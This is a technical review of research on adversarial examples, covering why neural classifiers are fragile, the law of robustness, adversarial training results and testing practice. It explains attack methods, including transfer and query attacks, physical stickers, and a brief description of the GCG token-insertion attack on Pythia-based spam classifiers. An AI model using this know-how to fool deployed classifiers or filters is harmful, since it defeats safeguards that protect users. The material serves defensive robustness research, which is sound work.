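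In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with a known manifold to test which direction attacks take relative to it. A program generated the images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a small convolutional network and searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles.

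They also searched for adversarial examples along the manifold, by changing only the settings of the program that draws the letters. This attack also worked, but much less often. On real handwriting, where they had to approximate the manifold, the attack made meaningful changes such as removing the tail of an 8. More training data reduced these errors along the manifold, just as it reduced ordinary test errors, but it did not make the network more robust to ordinary attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors along the manifold are failures to generalise.

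Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, extended this using drawings of curves that either cross themselves or don't. A program draws each curve and can compute its correct label even after an attack changes the curve. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings, using each one once.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| Best attack along the manifold | 94.8% |
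| Attack on the pixels, Euclidean radius 0.15 | 12.86% |

If spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, the pixel attack's change would be less than one step out of 255 per pixel. The attack succeeded on both easy and hard drawings, whereas the errors along the manifold were mostly on curves that nearly cross or barely cross.

The labels in this experiment contained no errors, and the network could not memorise drawings by seeing them repeatedly. It probably got about as many training drawings wrong as test drawings, so it was fragile without interpolating.

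### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a picture of the decision boundary that would explain these results. Imagine that all images lie on a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with clusters of cats and clusters of dogs. In their model, the boundary is a second sheet that lies almost on top of the first, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than the set of vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. An attacker can therefore move a cat across the boundary with a short step straight down, without carrying it over to the dogs.

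They argue that training produces this shape in two phases. In a fast clinging phase, the boundary moves close to the image manifold. In a slower dimpling phase, it bends up or down around the training images to put each one on the correct side. If the network's output changes steeply with distance from the manifold, shallow dimples are enough, and these are easier to learn. But the steepness makes the images easy to attack.

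A two-layer network trained on a flat sheet of points in three dimensions developed such a boundary. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That pattern fits the two phases, although the distance was already small at the start.

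They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks off it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions had to go only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted ones. The table shows how much farther attacks along the manifold had to go. The last column gives the increase expected if the network's output were nearly linear around each image and its gradient pointed in a random direction.

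| Dataset | Dimensions of the approximate manifold | Distance along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Expected for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet (goldfish and sharks) | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The two columns are similar for the photographs, and on MNIST the networks were more sensitive along the manifold than a random gradient would be. Attacks leave the manifold mainly because most directions lead off it. These measurements therefore don't show that the boundary has the shape of the manifold, since a boundary unrelated to it would give similar figures. The autoencoder's approximation is also coarse, since its CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.9 away from the originals, while an adversarial example was about 0.3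 away.

The model offers another explanation of why a network can learn from adversarial images with the wrong labels. An attack on the first network pushes each cat image down through the boundary, and the experimenter labels the result "dog". A second network trained on these images has to put its boundary just above the shifted image. The original image is higher still, so the second network labels it correctly. This explains the second network's accuracy on the original images used in the attack. The network can label new photographs correctly only if the dimples also extend to similar images, and the model doesn't specify which images count as similar. Shamir and colleagues say their account doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on non-robust features.

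These accounts leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) explains why this is a problem for any account that relies on gaps in the training data. If a network's behaviour off the manifold were just an accident of training, different networks should behave differently there. Yet attacks do transfer, and the second network may even give the image the same wrong label. Staying close to the same manifold doesn't by itself explain this, because thousands of directions lead off the manifold and two boundaries can be steepest in different ones.

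### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues prove a version of the off-manifold account for two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that the manifold is flat and passes through the origin, so that all the data lie in a subspace. The input has d coordinates, and ℓ dimensions are perpendicular to the data. Each of the m hidden units starts with random weights of variance 1/d, and training changes only these weights. The argument has three steps:

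1. Every step of gradient descent changes a unit's weight vector by a weighted sum of training inputs. These all lie in the subspace, so the change does too.
2. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts.
3. This part has no effect on ordinary inputs, because its dot product with them is zero. It does affect the output once an attacker moves the input off the subspace.

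Their first theorem shows that, at an input with k active units, the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least √(kℓ/2md) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

Suppose d is 3,072, the data lie in 98 dimensions, and half the units are active. The theorem guarantees a gradient length of at least 0.49, and the typical length is about 0.70. If the output is 1 and the gradient stays about the same nearby, a step of about 1.4 flips the answer at the typical gradient length. An input with coordinates of size about 1 has a length of about 55, so the step is about 2.6% of the input's length.

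A second theorem proves that a perturbation perpendicular to the data does flip the answer. Its length is at most

8√2 × |f(x)| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ),

where f(x) is the output and k′ is the number of active units that push against the current answer. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger ℓ is and the shorter the perturbation. One direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the sign and length vary. The bound is loose, however. If a quarter of the units push against the answer in the example above, it allows a perturbation of length 46, nearly as long as the input. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) × ln(m²d), which in the example permits no more than eight hidden units.

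Neither theorem uses the labels or requires the network to fit them, so this fragility is independent of interpolation. It also differs from the fragility that follows from the maximum-margin theorem, because as training continues indefinitely, the trained weights grow until the leftover weights no longer matter. Nor does it fully fit the dimpled manifold model. Here the network has steep gradients perpendicular to the data from the start and training fails to remove them, whereas in that model the network develops them to make learning easier.

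Both proposed remedies shrink the leftover weights:

- **Smaller starting weights.** Reducing their standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the perpendicular gradient to 1/√d. An attacker then needs a perturbation about as long as the input itself. For 3,072 coordinates, this means starting with weights 78 times smaller.
- **A penalty on squared weights.** With learning rate η and penalty λ, each step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, shrinking them 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps, or some 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

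Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Unrestricted attacks and attacks off the subspace then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace were hardly affected, as the theory predicts. But the projection left the other 752 dimensions completely empty. In real photographs, such dimensions are only nearly empty, so training does change the weights there. Random weights, including those left over from initialization, also can't explain why the same adversarial examples fool different networks.

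### How much of image space counts as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which the samples vary. It has the same formula as the effective rank R in the theory of benign overfitting, but it covers all directions.

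The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy. For natural images of one class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. Most of the inputs that such a network confidently classifies as cats look like static to a person.

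Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect this with fragility. They replace the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre in a cube with D dimensions and sides of length 1. The difference between two random points in the cube has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid doesn't extend at all in D − d directions, and these add (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. In the other d directions the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid's average radius R covers part of that. The expected squared distance is therefore about

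(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where the second term is zero if R exceeds √(d/6). In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

The formula also shows that a perceptual manifold comes close to other images only if it is large as well as high-dimensional. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to D/6, or 512, for every d. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, while an attack that changes every colour value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of only 1.7.

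They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and their perceptual manifolds were farther from random static. The most robust networks still had ratios of about 250. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the ratio was only 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. A person could recognise samples from these three classes, but samples from nearly all the other classes and networks looked like noise.

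Salvatore and colleagues see this as evidence that the excess dimensions cause adversarial examples. The correlation is clear, but there are other ways to explain it:

- **The two measurements overlap.** Random static already has a participation ratio of about 3,072. If the search barely has to change it to make the network confident, the samples keep that ratio. A high ratio is then partly a sign that the perceptual manifold is close to everything, which is what fragility means.
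- **The threshold affects robust networks more.** An ordinary network often gives correctly labelled photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, while a robust one gives them 0.6 to 0.7. Requiring 0.9 therefore leaves out many real photographs for robust networks, and could lower their ratios.
- **Training may cause both.** None of the networks was trained to have a low participation ratio. Adversarial training could push other classes' regions away from each image, which would raise robust accuracy and lower the ratio together.

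Strictly speaking, every network's perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a confident network stays confident if any pixel changes by a small enough amount. The ratio describes the manifold's shape. To test whether that shape matters, researchers would have to train networks to have lower ratios, without using adversarial examples in training, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

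CLIP learns to match images with captions and has no fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. A typical photograph of a cat has about half that similarity to the caption "an image of a cat". At full resolution, the participation ratio of the images they found was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. It was just as high when the caption was a string of random letters. The excess dimensions therefore don't depend on how complicated a concept is or on training with class labels.

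### Is high dimension enough?

Some theorems derive adversarial examples from the number of dimensions alone. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any set that isn't tiny. *Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, studies this with two classes that lie on concentric spheres.

If data lie on a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can be extremely accurate and still have errors close to almost every input. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point typically has a size of only 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Suppose a classifier is wrong only where the first coordinate is unusually large, and that this region contains 1% of the sphere. The region begins where the first coordinate is 0.042, so a typical point is only about 0.042 from an error. If the error rate is reduced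 to one in ten million, the region still begins at only 0.094.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a theorem that Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2018, which applies even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half the cube of possible images to a class, and the density of that class is nowhere higher than U. Then an image from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

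1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If a class fills half the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 98.6% of its images are vulnerable at ε = 1. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so in a larger image a perturbation of the same total size changes each pixel less on average.

Photographs fill less than half the cube. Suppose instead that a class uses only half the range of each of 3,072 colour values. Then U is 2^3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of real classes by fitting a box around many altered copies of the images. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. For volumes this small, the theorem guarantees nothing about realistic perturbations.

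Human vision is another reason to doubt that high dimension makes fragility inevitable. A theorem about every possible classifier would also apply to people, yet people still label most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Those attacks targeted networks, and nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system to design equivalent ones, so people may have weaknesses that these attacks don't expose. But human accuracy on these images shows that a classifier can resist the perturbations that defeat networks.

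More pixels can still make attacks easier in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections, with and without defences, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the change needed was about 6 to more than 20 times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest.

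The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, and their perturbations were between 1.3 and 2.7 times as long. The concentration argument suggests that the total length would stay the same, which would make the squared change per pixel fall 39-fold. The result also differs from that of Tanay and Griffin, who enlarged handwritten digits and found that the perturbation per pixel stayed the same. Enlarging a small image adds no information. The researchers here instead shrank large photographs, so their larger images contained fine detail that a network could come to rely on.

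The networks built on CLIP resized every image to 224 × 224 before passing it to the same frozen encoder, so the encoder's input never grew. The squared change per pixel on the seed photographs still fell tenfold. At least part of the effect must therefore have a cause other than the size of the network's input, such as the finer control an attacker has over a larger image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

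### Faint directions and fitted noise

Interpolation theory also depends on the geometry of the data, because the proofs for linear models require many directions in which inputs barely vary. Photographs have many such directions. If 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, the other 2,974 have, on average, about 1/270 as much variance per direction as those 98.

CIFAR-10's pixels have too few low-variance directions for benign overfitting, because the dataset has far more training images than each image has colour values. A linear model of the pixels couldn't fit a random error in every label, let alone do so without harming its predictions on new images. A network can fit such errors because it has far more internal features than there are pixels. For the linear account to apply to a network, those features must have many low-variance directions, and small changes to the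 pixels must be able to move an image along them. Measurements of the pixels alone can't establish either condition.

The three accounts differ on what a network's weights contain in directions where the data vary little or not at all. According to Melamed and colleagues, it is random weight left over from the start of training. In Hao and Zhang's model it is stored label noise, and for Ilyas and colleagues it is weak but real evidence about the class. All three produce perturbations that leave the manifold, so observing that attacks do so can't show which account is right. Where the data don't vary at all, the minimum-norm interpolator has no weight, so any fragility there must come from the starting weights. Where the data vary slightly, smaller starting weights would remove only the leftover random weight, and correct labels would remove only the stored label noise.

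Kindermans and Staats came close to testing the geometric account directly. They trained another network on drawings with random noise added to every pixel, so that the training data extended in all directions. As with the attack restricted to the manifold, most of the adversarial errors disappeared, and those that remained were mostly on difficult drawings. Interpolation theory predicts the same improvement, because in linear regression, adding noise of variance s² to each input coordinate raises the expected squared error by s²‖θ̂‖². This is a ridge penalty, which shortens the weight vector. But the weight that the noise removed in this experiment can't have come from fitting label errors, because the labels had none.

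## Do larger networks or adversarial training remove the fragility?

Kindermans and Staats made a network harder to fool by changing its training data. Researchers more often try larger networks or adversarial training. Interpolation theory is relevant to both, because a model needs extra parameters to fit noise smoothly, and adversarial training can also produce a network that fits every training label.

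### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input moves. If the output for an image is 1 and the decision boundary is at 0, a network with Lipschitz constant L keeps its answer under any perturbation shorter than 1/L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d coordinates each, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

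√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here the inputs have a length of about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, and the model's average squared training error is below the variance of that noise. If it is only slightly below, the bound is weaker.
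- No parameter is extremely large, and a small change to the parameters changes the output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs and random points on a sphere have this property. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and pick one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. Because of isoperimetry, the function can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. One of those two sets has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). Roughly half the examples have the corresponding label, and the function fits them only if they all fall in that set, which happens with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with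 p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 images × 3,072 dimensions, or about 154 million. The formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters, 3.9 for one with 10 million, and 1 for one with 154 million. Taken at face value, it would allow a model with 10 million parameters to withstand perturbations with a quarter of the image's norm. Ordinary image networks fail at around 1% of the norm, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain most of their fragility.

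*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the bound with explicit constants, but its value is less than 1/512 of the formula's. For random labels on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this bound exceeds 1 only if the model has fewer than about 150 parameters. The law therefore describes how the required size grows with the data, but not how robust a particular network is.

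Peter also extends the law to inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The bound keeps its form as long as the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. It weakens for larger models, and Peter shows that for some distributions very large models can be smoother than the original law permits. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any bounded inputs, but their bound is only √(n/p). Because this bound lacks the factor d, it does not imply that fitting the data smoothly takes more parameters than fitting it at all.

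### Size is necessary but not sufficient

The law limits how smooth a model of a given size can be, but training may produce a model much rougher than that limit. Peter cites a 2023 analysis in which models with random, fixed features stay non-robust at every size, while some neural tangent kernel models become as smooth as the law allows once they have about nd parameters. On clustered data, two-layer networks trained by gradient flow are fragile at any width.

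Smoothness doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs either. To show that nd parameters suffice for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke build a function that has a smooth bump at each training input, with the label as its height, and is zero everywhere else. It fits all the labels and has a small Lipschitz constant. But in high dimensions a new input almost always lies outside every bump, so the function returns zero regardless of the correct label.

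The law also applies only to models that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid it. In this respect the law supports the interpolation account, since the extra parameters are needed to fit noise smoothly, not to predict well.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If d is the number of pixels, nd is 47 million. Because images lie near a lower-dimensional manifold, they instead assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which reduced the estimate to between 1 and 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion. Networks trained for robustness by then had 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because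 the networks were too small.

They call this comparison highly speculative, and it depends almost entirely on the choice of d. They also mention an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would make nd only 560 million, within the size range of the networks they considered too small.

### The two-layer conjecture

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021) first conjectured the law for networks with one hidden layer, in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*. They proposed that any such network with k hidden units that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k), however large its weights are. The network has about kd parameters, so this bound agrees with the general formula. Bubeck and Sellke proved this bound only for weights of limited size.

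*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes that limit for ReLU and all other piecewise linear activations, though its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. The older proof counts parameter settings, which is impossible if the weights have no limit, so Shmalo counts functions instead. Each ReLU unit creates a crease in the network's output, where the slope changes, and creases in different places can't cancel each other. In a function with Lipschitz constant L, the slope can change by at most 2L at a crease. A network with a small L therefore has only weak creases, which limits how many different functions it can represent.

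The original conjecture is still open in late 2026. Nobody has removed the logarithmic factor in general, and for other activations Shmalo's results cover only narrow networks. Peter, writing in November 2026, still describes Shmalo's theorem as the current state of the problem. The conjecture can't extend to deeper networks without a limit on the weights, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law.

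### When extra parameters hurt

Hassani and Javanmard (2022) found in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* that larger models can be less robust. In their two-layer network, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and adversarial training sets only the output weights. Each label is a linear function of the input, with a weight vector of length 1, and may include noise. They derived a formula for the adversarial risk when the numbers of examples, input coordinates and hidden units all grow in proportion. Simulations with 300 examples and 100 coordinates matched the formula closely.

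Without an attack, the error is lowest with infinitely many hidden units. But with three examples per coordinate, noiseless labels and an attack radius of up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite number of units, above the number of examples, and rises as more are added. In one setting with a radius of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per coordinate, every increase in the number of units raises the adversarial risk.

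At a radius of 1, the trained network does worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. An attack of that radius changes even the true function's output by 1, which is one standard deviation of the correct answers. With a noise variance of 0.5, the true function would therefore also do worse, with an adversarial risk of about 2.6 compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero.

These results are compatible with the law of robustness. The law concerns the smoothest possible model that fits noisy labels, while Hassani and Javanmard study the model that adversarial training finds, which need not fit the labels, and measure its error on new inputs. As they point out, a small model that leaves some training error can also have a small Lipschitz constant. More parameters help if a model has to fit noise, but they can do harm if leaving the noise unfitted would give better results.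 Their network also has a random first layer, so it can't use extra hidden units to learn better features.

### Fitting wrong labels and staying robust

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that a linear classifier can overfit noisy labels and still be robust. Their data have two classes centred at μ and −μ, and every input adds independent random variation in each of d coordinates. Apart from constants, the main conditions are:

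- Only a small share of the labels is wrong.
- The dimension d is at least n² log n and at least n‖μ‖², where n is the number of examples.
- The signal ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4).
- The attack radius is smaller than the margin and, for Euclidean attacks, small compared with ‖μ‖.

After enough adversarial training, the classifier's error on new inputs is close to the share of wrong labels. This is nearly the lowest error possible because the test labels contain the same kind of mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that the error is also close to this level under moderate attacks.

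A simpler classifier shows why this is possible. Its training set has 100 examples with 100,000 coordinates each, and 10 of the labels are wrong. The random variation in each coordinate has variance 1, and ‖μ‖ is 30. The weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The 10 wrong labels cancel 10 of the right ones, which leaves 80μ plus random variation of length about √(100 × 100,000), or 3,160. A typical new input lies about 18 from this classifier's boundary, compared with 30 for the best possible classifier. The classifier still fits all 10 wrong labels, because each mislabelled example's own term in the sum affects its score more than the other 99 terms combined.

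Stored noise thus reduces this classifier's robustness by 40%, far less than in Hao and Zhang's theorem, which treats any change in a regression prediction as an error. The loss is smaller here because a classifier makes an error only if the label flips, and the class centres are 60 apart.

The condition on the dimension is severe. If its constant is 1, a training set of 50,000 images requires about 27 billion coordinates per image. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) object in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that Chen and colleagues never showed that their classifier fits the noisy training labels under attack.

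They prove this for two-layer networks on nearly the same kind of data and under similar conditions. A small share of the labels is wrong, the attack radius α is at most ‖μ‖, and the dimension is at least n‖μ‖² and n²(log n + α²). The starting weights must be very small, so that the network leaves the lazy regime, in which networks stay fragile. Adversarial training then brings the training loss under attack close to zero. For small attacks, the error rate on new inputs still approaches the share of wrong labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that medical data, with few patients and many measurements per patient, could satisfy the condition on dimension.

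Both theorems apply only to data with one cluster per class. On such data, averaging all the examples of a class is close to the best strategy, although it makes two-layer networks fragile when there are many clusters. The theorems therefore prove that a model can fit noise and still be robust, but only on data that lack one of the main causes of fragility.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that some deep networks have almost no adversarial training error and are also robust on new inputs. The proof assumes that the two classes are at least twice the attack radius apart, and that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input and never comes close to one half. If the probability is smooth enough, the number of parameters need only be proportional to the number of examples. But Shi and colleagues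 construct these networks by hand, so their proof doesn't show that training would find one.

Feng and Paudice (2026) prove a more direct result about training for linear classifiers in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. If some linear classifier gets every training example right under attack, adversarial training with any constant step size converges to the classifier with the largest margin under attack. But it converges slowly. After t steps, the error in the direction of the weights can still be about ln(ln t)/ln t, which is 0.19 after a million steps. They also show that for any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the training loss is still well above its minimum.

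### Robust overfitting

In practice, adversarial training of deep networks does not overfit benignly, as Rice and colleagues showed in 2020. Wang and colleagues describe how the loss on attacked test images started to rise after the first cut in the learning rate, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This is called robust overfitting. Shi and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, at radius 8/255, the network ended with almost no errors on attacked training images but got nearly 50% of attacked test images wrong, and slightly under 20% of unaltered ones.

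One remedy is to stop training early, as Bubeck and Sellke's argument suggests. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that early stopping works for very wide networks in the lazy regime, even with ordinary training. If training stops at the right time, the adversarial risk falls with more data at the best rate any method can guarantee. The risk diverges if training continues until the network fits the noise. They also cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training makes such networks less robust.

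Fitting too closely therefore does harm deep networks, but the CIFAR-10 figures show that the harm is limited. The overfitted network had fitted nearly all its training images, as ordinary networks do, but it still got about half the attacked test images right, while ordinary networks get none right. Interpolation can't explain that difference, because both kinds of network interpolate.

### Records and scaling

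The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench is 73.71% at radius 8/255, from a model that scores 93.68% on unaltered images. Bunzel reports 75.28% for another model, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench date from 2024. The RobustBench record for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%.

The table entries suggest how much network size and data contribute. All the networks are residual networks, and all the extra images are synthetic.

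| Network | Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 2021 | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 2021 | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 2021 | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2023 | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2023 | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 2024 | 73.71% |

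The three networks from 2021 use the same method. The largest has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its robust accuracy is 7.6 points higher. Between 2020 and 2023, the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 rose by 13.6 points with no change in size, because of synthetic images and better training methods. The quality of the images seems to matter as well. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million images from a better generator did better than the much larger network from 2021 trained with 100 million.

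These gains don't contradict the law of robustness. Using 100 million images raises nd to about 300 billion, far more than the number of parameters in any of these networks, but the law applies only if a network fits the noise in the labels, and more data makes that harder.

Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel found that the average loss is larger on harder datasets than on CIFAR-10, at 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

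Larger image models are also more robust in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The average attack success rate falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, from almost 50% for models like ResNet50 to below 15% for the largest, DINOv2-G. But this average covers random perturbations, masks, added objects and common image corruptions, so it is weak evidence about adversarial examples.

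For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a better test. It applied adversarial training to spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and measured how much computation was needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. The attack, called GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to insert. The computation needed grew roughly as the model's size to the power of 0.55 to 0.66, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Pretraining computation grew tenfold, so larger models needed less computation for defence relative to pretraining. But when adversarial training used a weaker attack based on random tokens, no model of any size reached the target.

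## What follows for networks used in safety-critical or hostile settings?

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks fail on about a quarter of attacked images. Anyone who uses a network where errors are dangerous should therefore assume that some small change to an input will fool it. The risk depends largely on whether someone is looking for that change.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A low test error is no evidence of robustness, as the worked linear example showed. A larger test set would only measure the ordinary error more precisely.

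Adding random noise to the test images is a poor way to check for adversarial examples, because the noise rarely points in the direction that reaches a decision boundary soonest. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, random noise typically moves the image towards or away from a flat decision boundary by only 1/388 of the noise's length (1/√d for an image with d coordinates). Noise ten times as long as the shortest attack has less than a one in 10^300 chance of crossing the boundary, and noise must be hundreds of times as long as that attack before it often crosses.

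Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared adversarial and random perturbations in real networks. They searched for a small adversarial perturbation of each image. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same image, up to five or ten times as long as the adversarial one. The figures for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs are medians over networks that each distinguish two classes.

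| Test images | Ordinary accuracy | Images with an adversarial example | Of these, fooled by noise up to 5 times as long | Fooled by noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | Not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 66.5% | 97.1% | Not measured | 1.4% |

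If the decision boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the attack would fool a CIFAR-10 network about once in 70 million tries. The real networks failed far more often, so their boundaries can't be flat at that scale, and the calculation underestimates how often noise fools them. Noise this strong also badly degrades a small picture. Even so, testing 2,000 times with noise up to five times as long as the attack missed more than 94% of the vulnerable images.

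Sutton and colleagues also prove that noise tests work on some classifiers. If typical inputs lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, random noise still has a fixed chance of causing an error. A noise test can expose a classifier that is unstable nearly everywhere, but it can miss adversarial examples when typical inputs lie even a small distance from the boundary.

Training on noisy images left the CIFAR-10 networks about as vulnerable as before and much less accurate. Kindermans and Staats had much better results with noisy drawings of curves, so how well this training works seems to depend on the data.

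A better test is to attack the network. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recommends in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that developers test a defence with strong attacks designed for it. One research group defeated 13 published defences this way, and another got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Developers should also test the version they will deploy, since storing the weights with fewer digits, as phones often require, can make a network less robust.

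### Accidents and attackers

The risk of accidents depends on how often harmful inputs occur. A network that fails on one ordinary image in a million should fail about ten times in ten million images. An attacker who finds one of those images can use it to cause the failure every time, so the risk from attacks depends on how much effort it takes to find one.

Small-norm perturbations are a good model of attacks by someone who can set the exact values of a digital input and needs the change to go unnoticed. This may describe someone uploading a picture past an automatic filter, if the picture must still look right to viewers. Keeping the network's weights secret is only a partial defence, because an attacker can query the network or train a substitute and transfer perturbations from it. According to NIST, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

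The model is less suitable when a camera records the input, because the perturbation must survive changes in distance, angle and lighting. Researchers have used black and white stickers to fool road-sign classifiers and printed glasses frames to fool face recognition. People can see these changes but may not find them suspicious.

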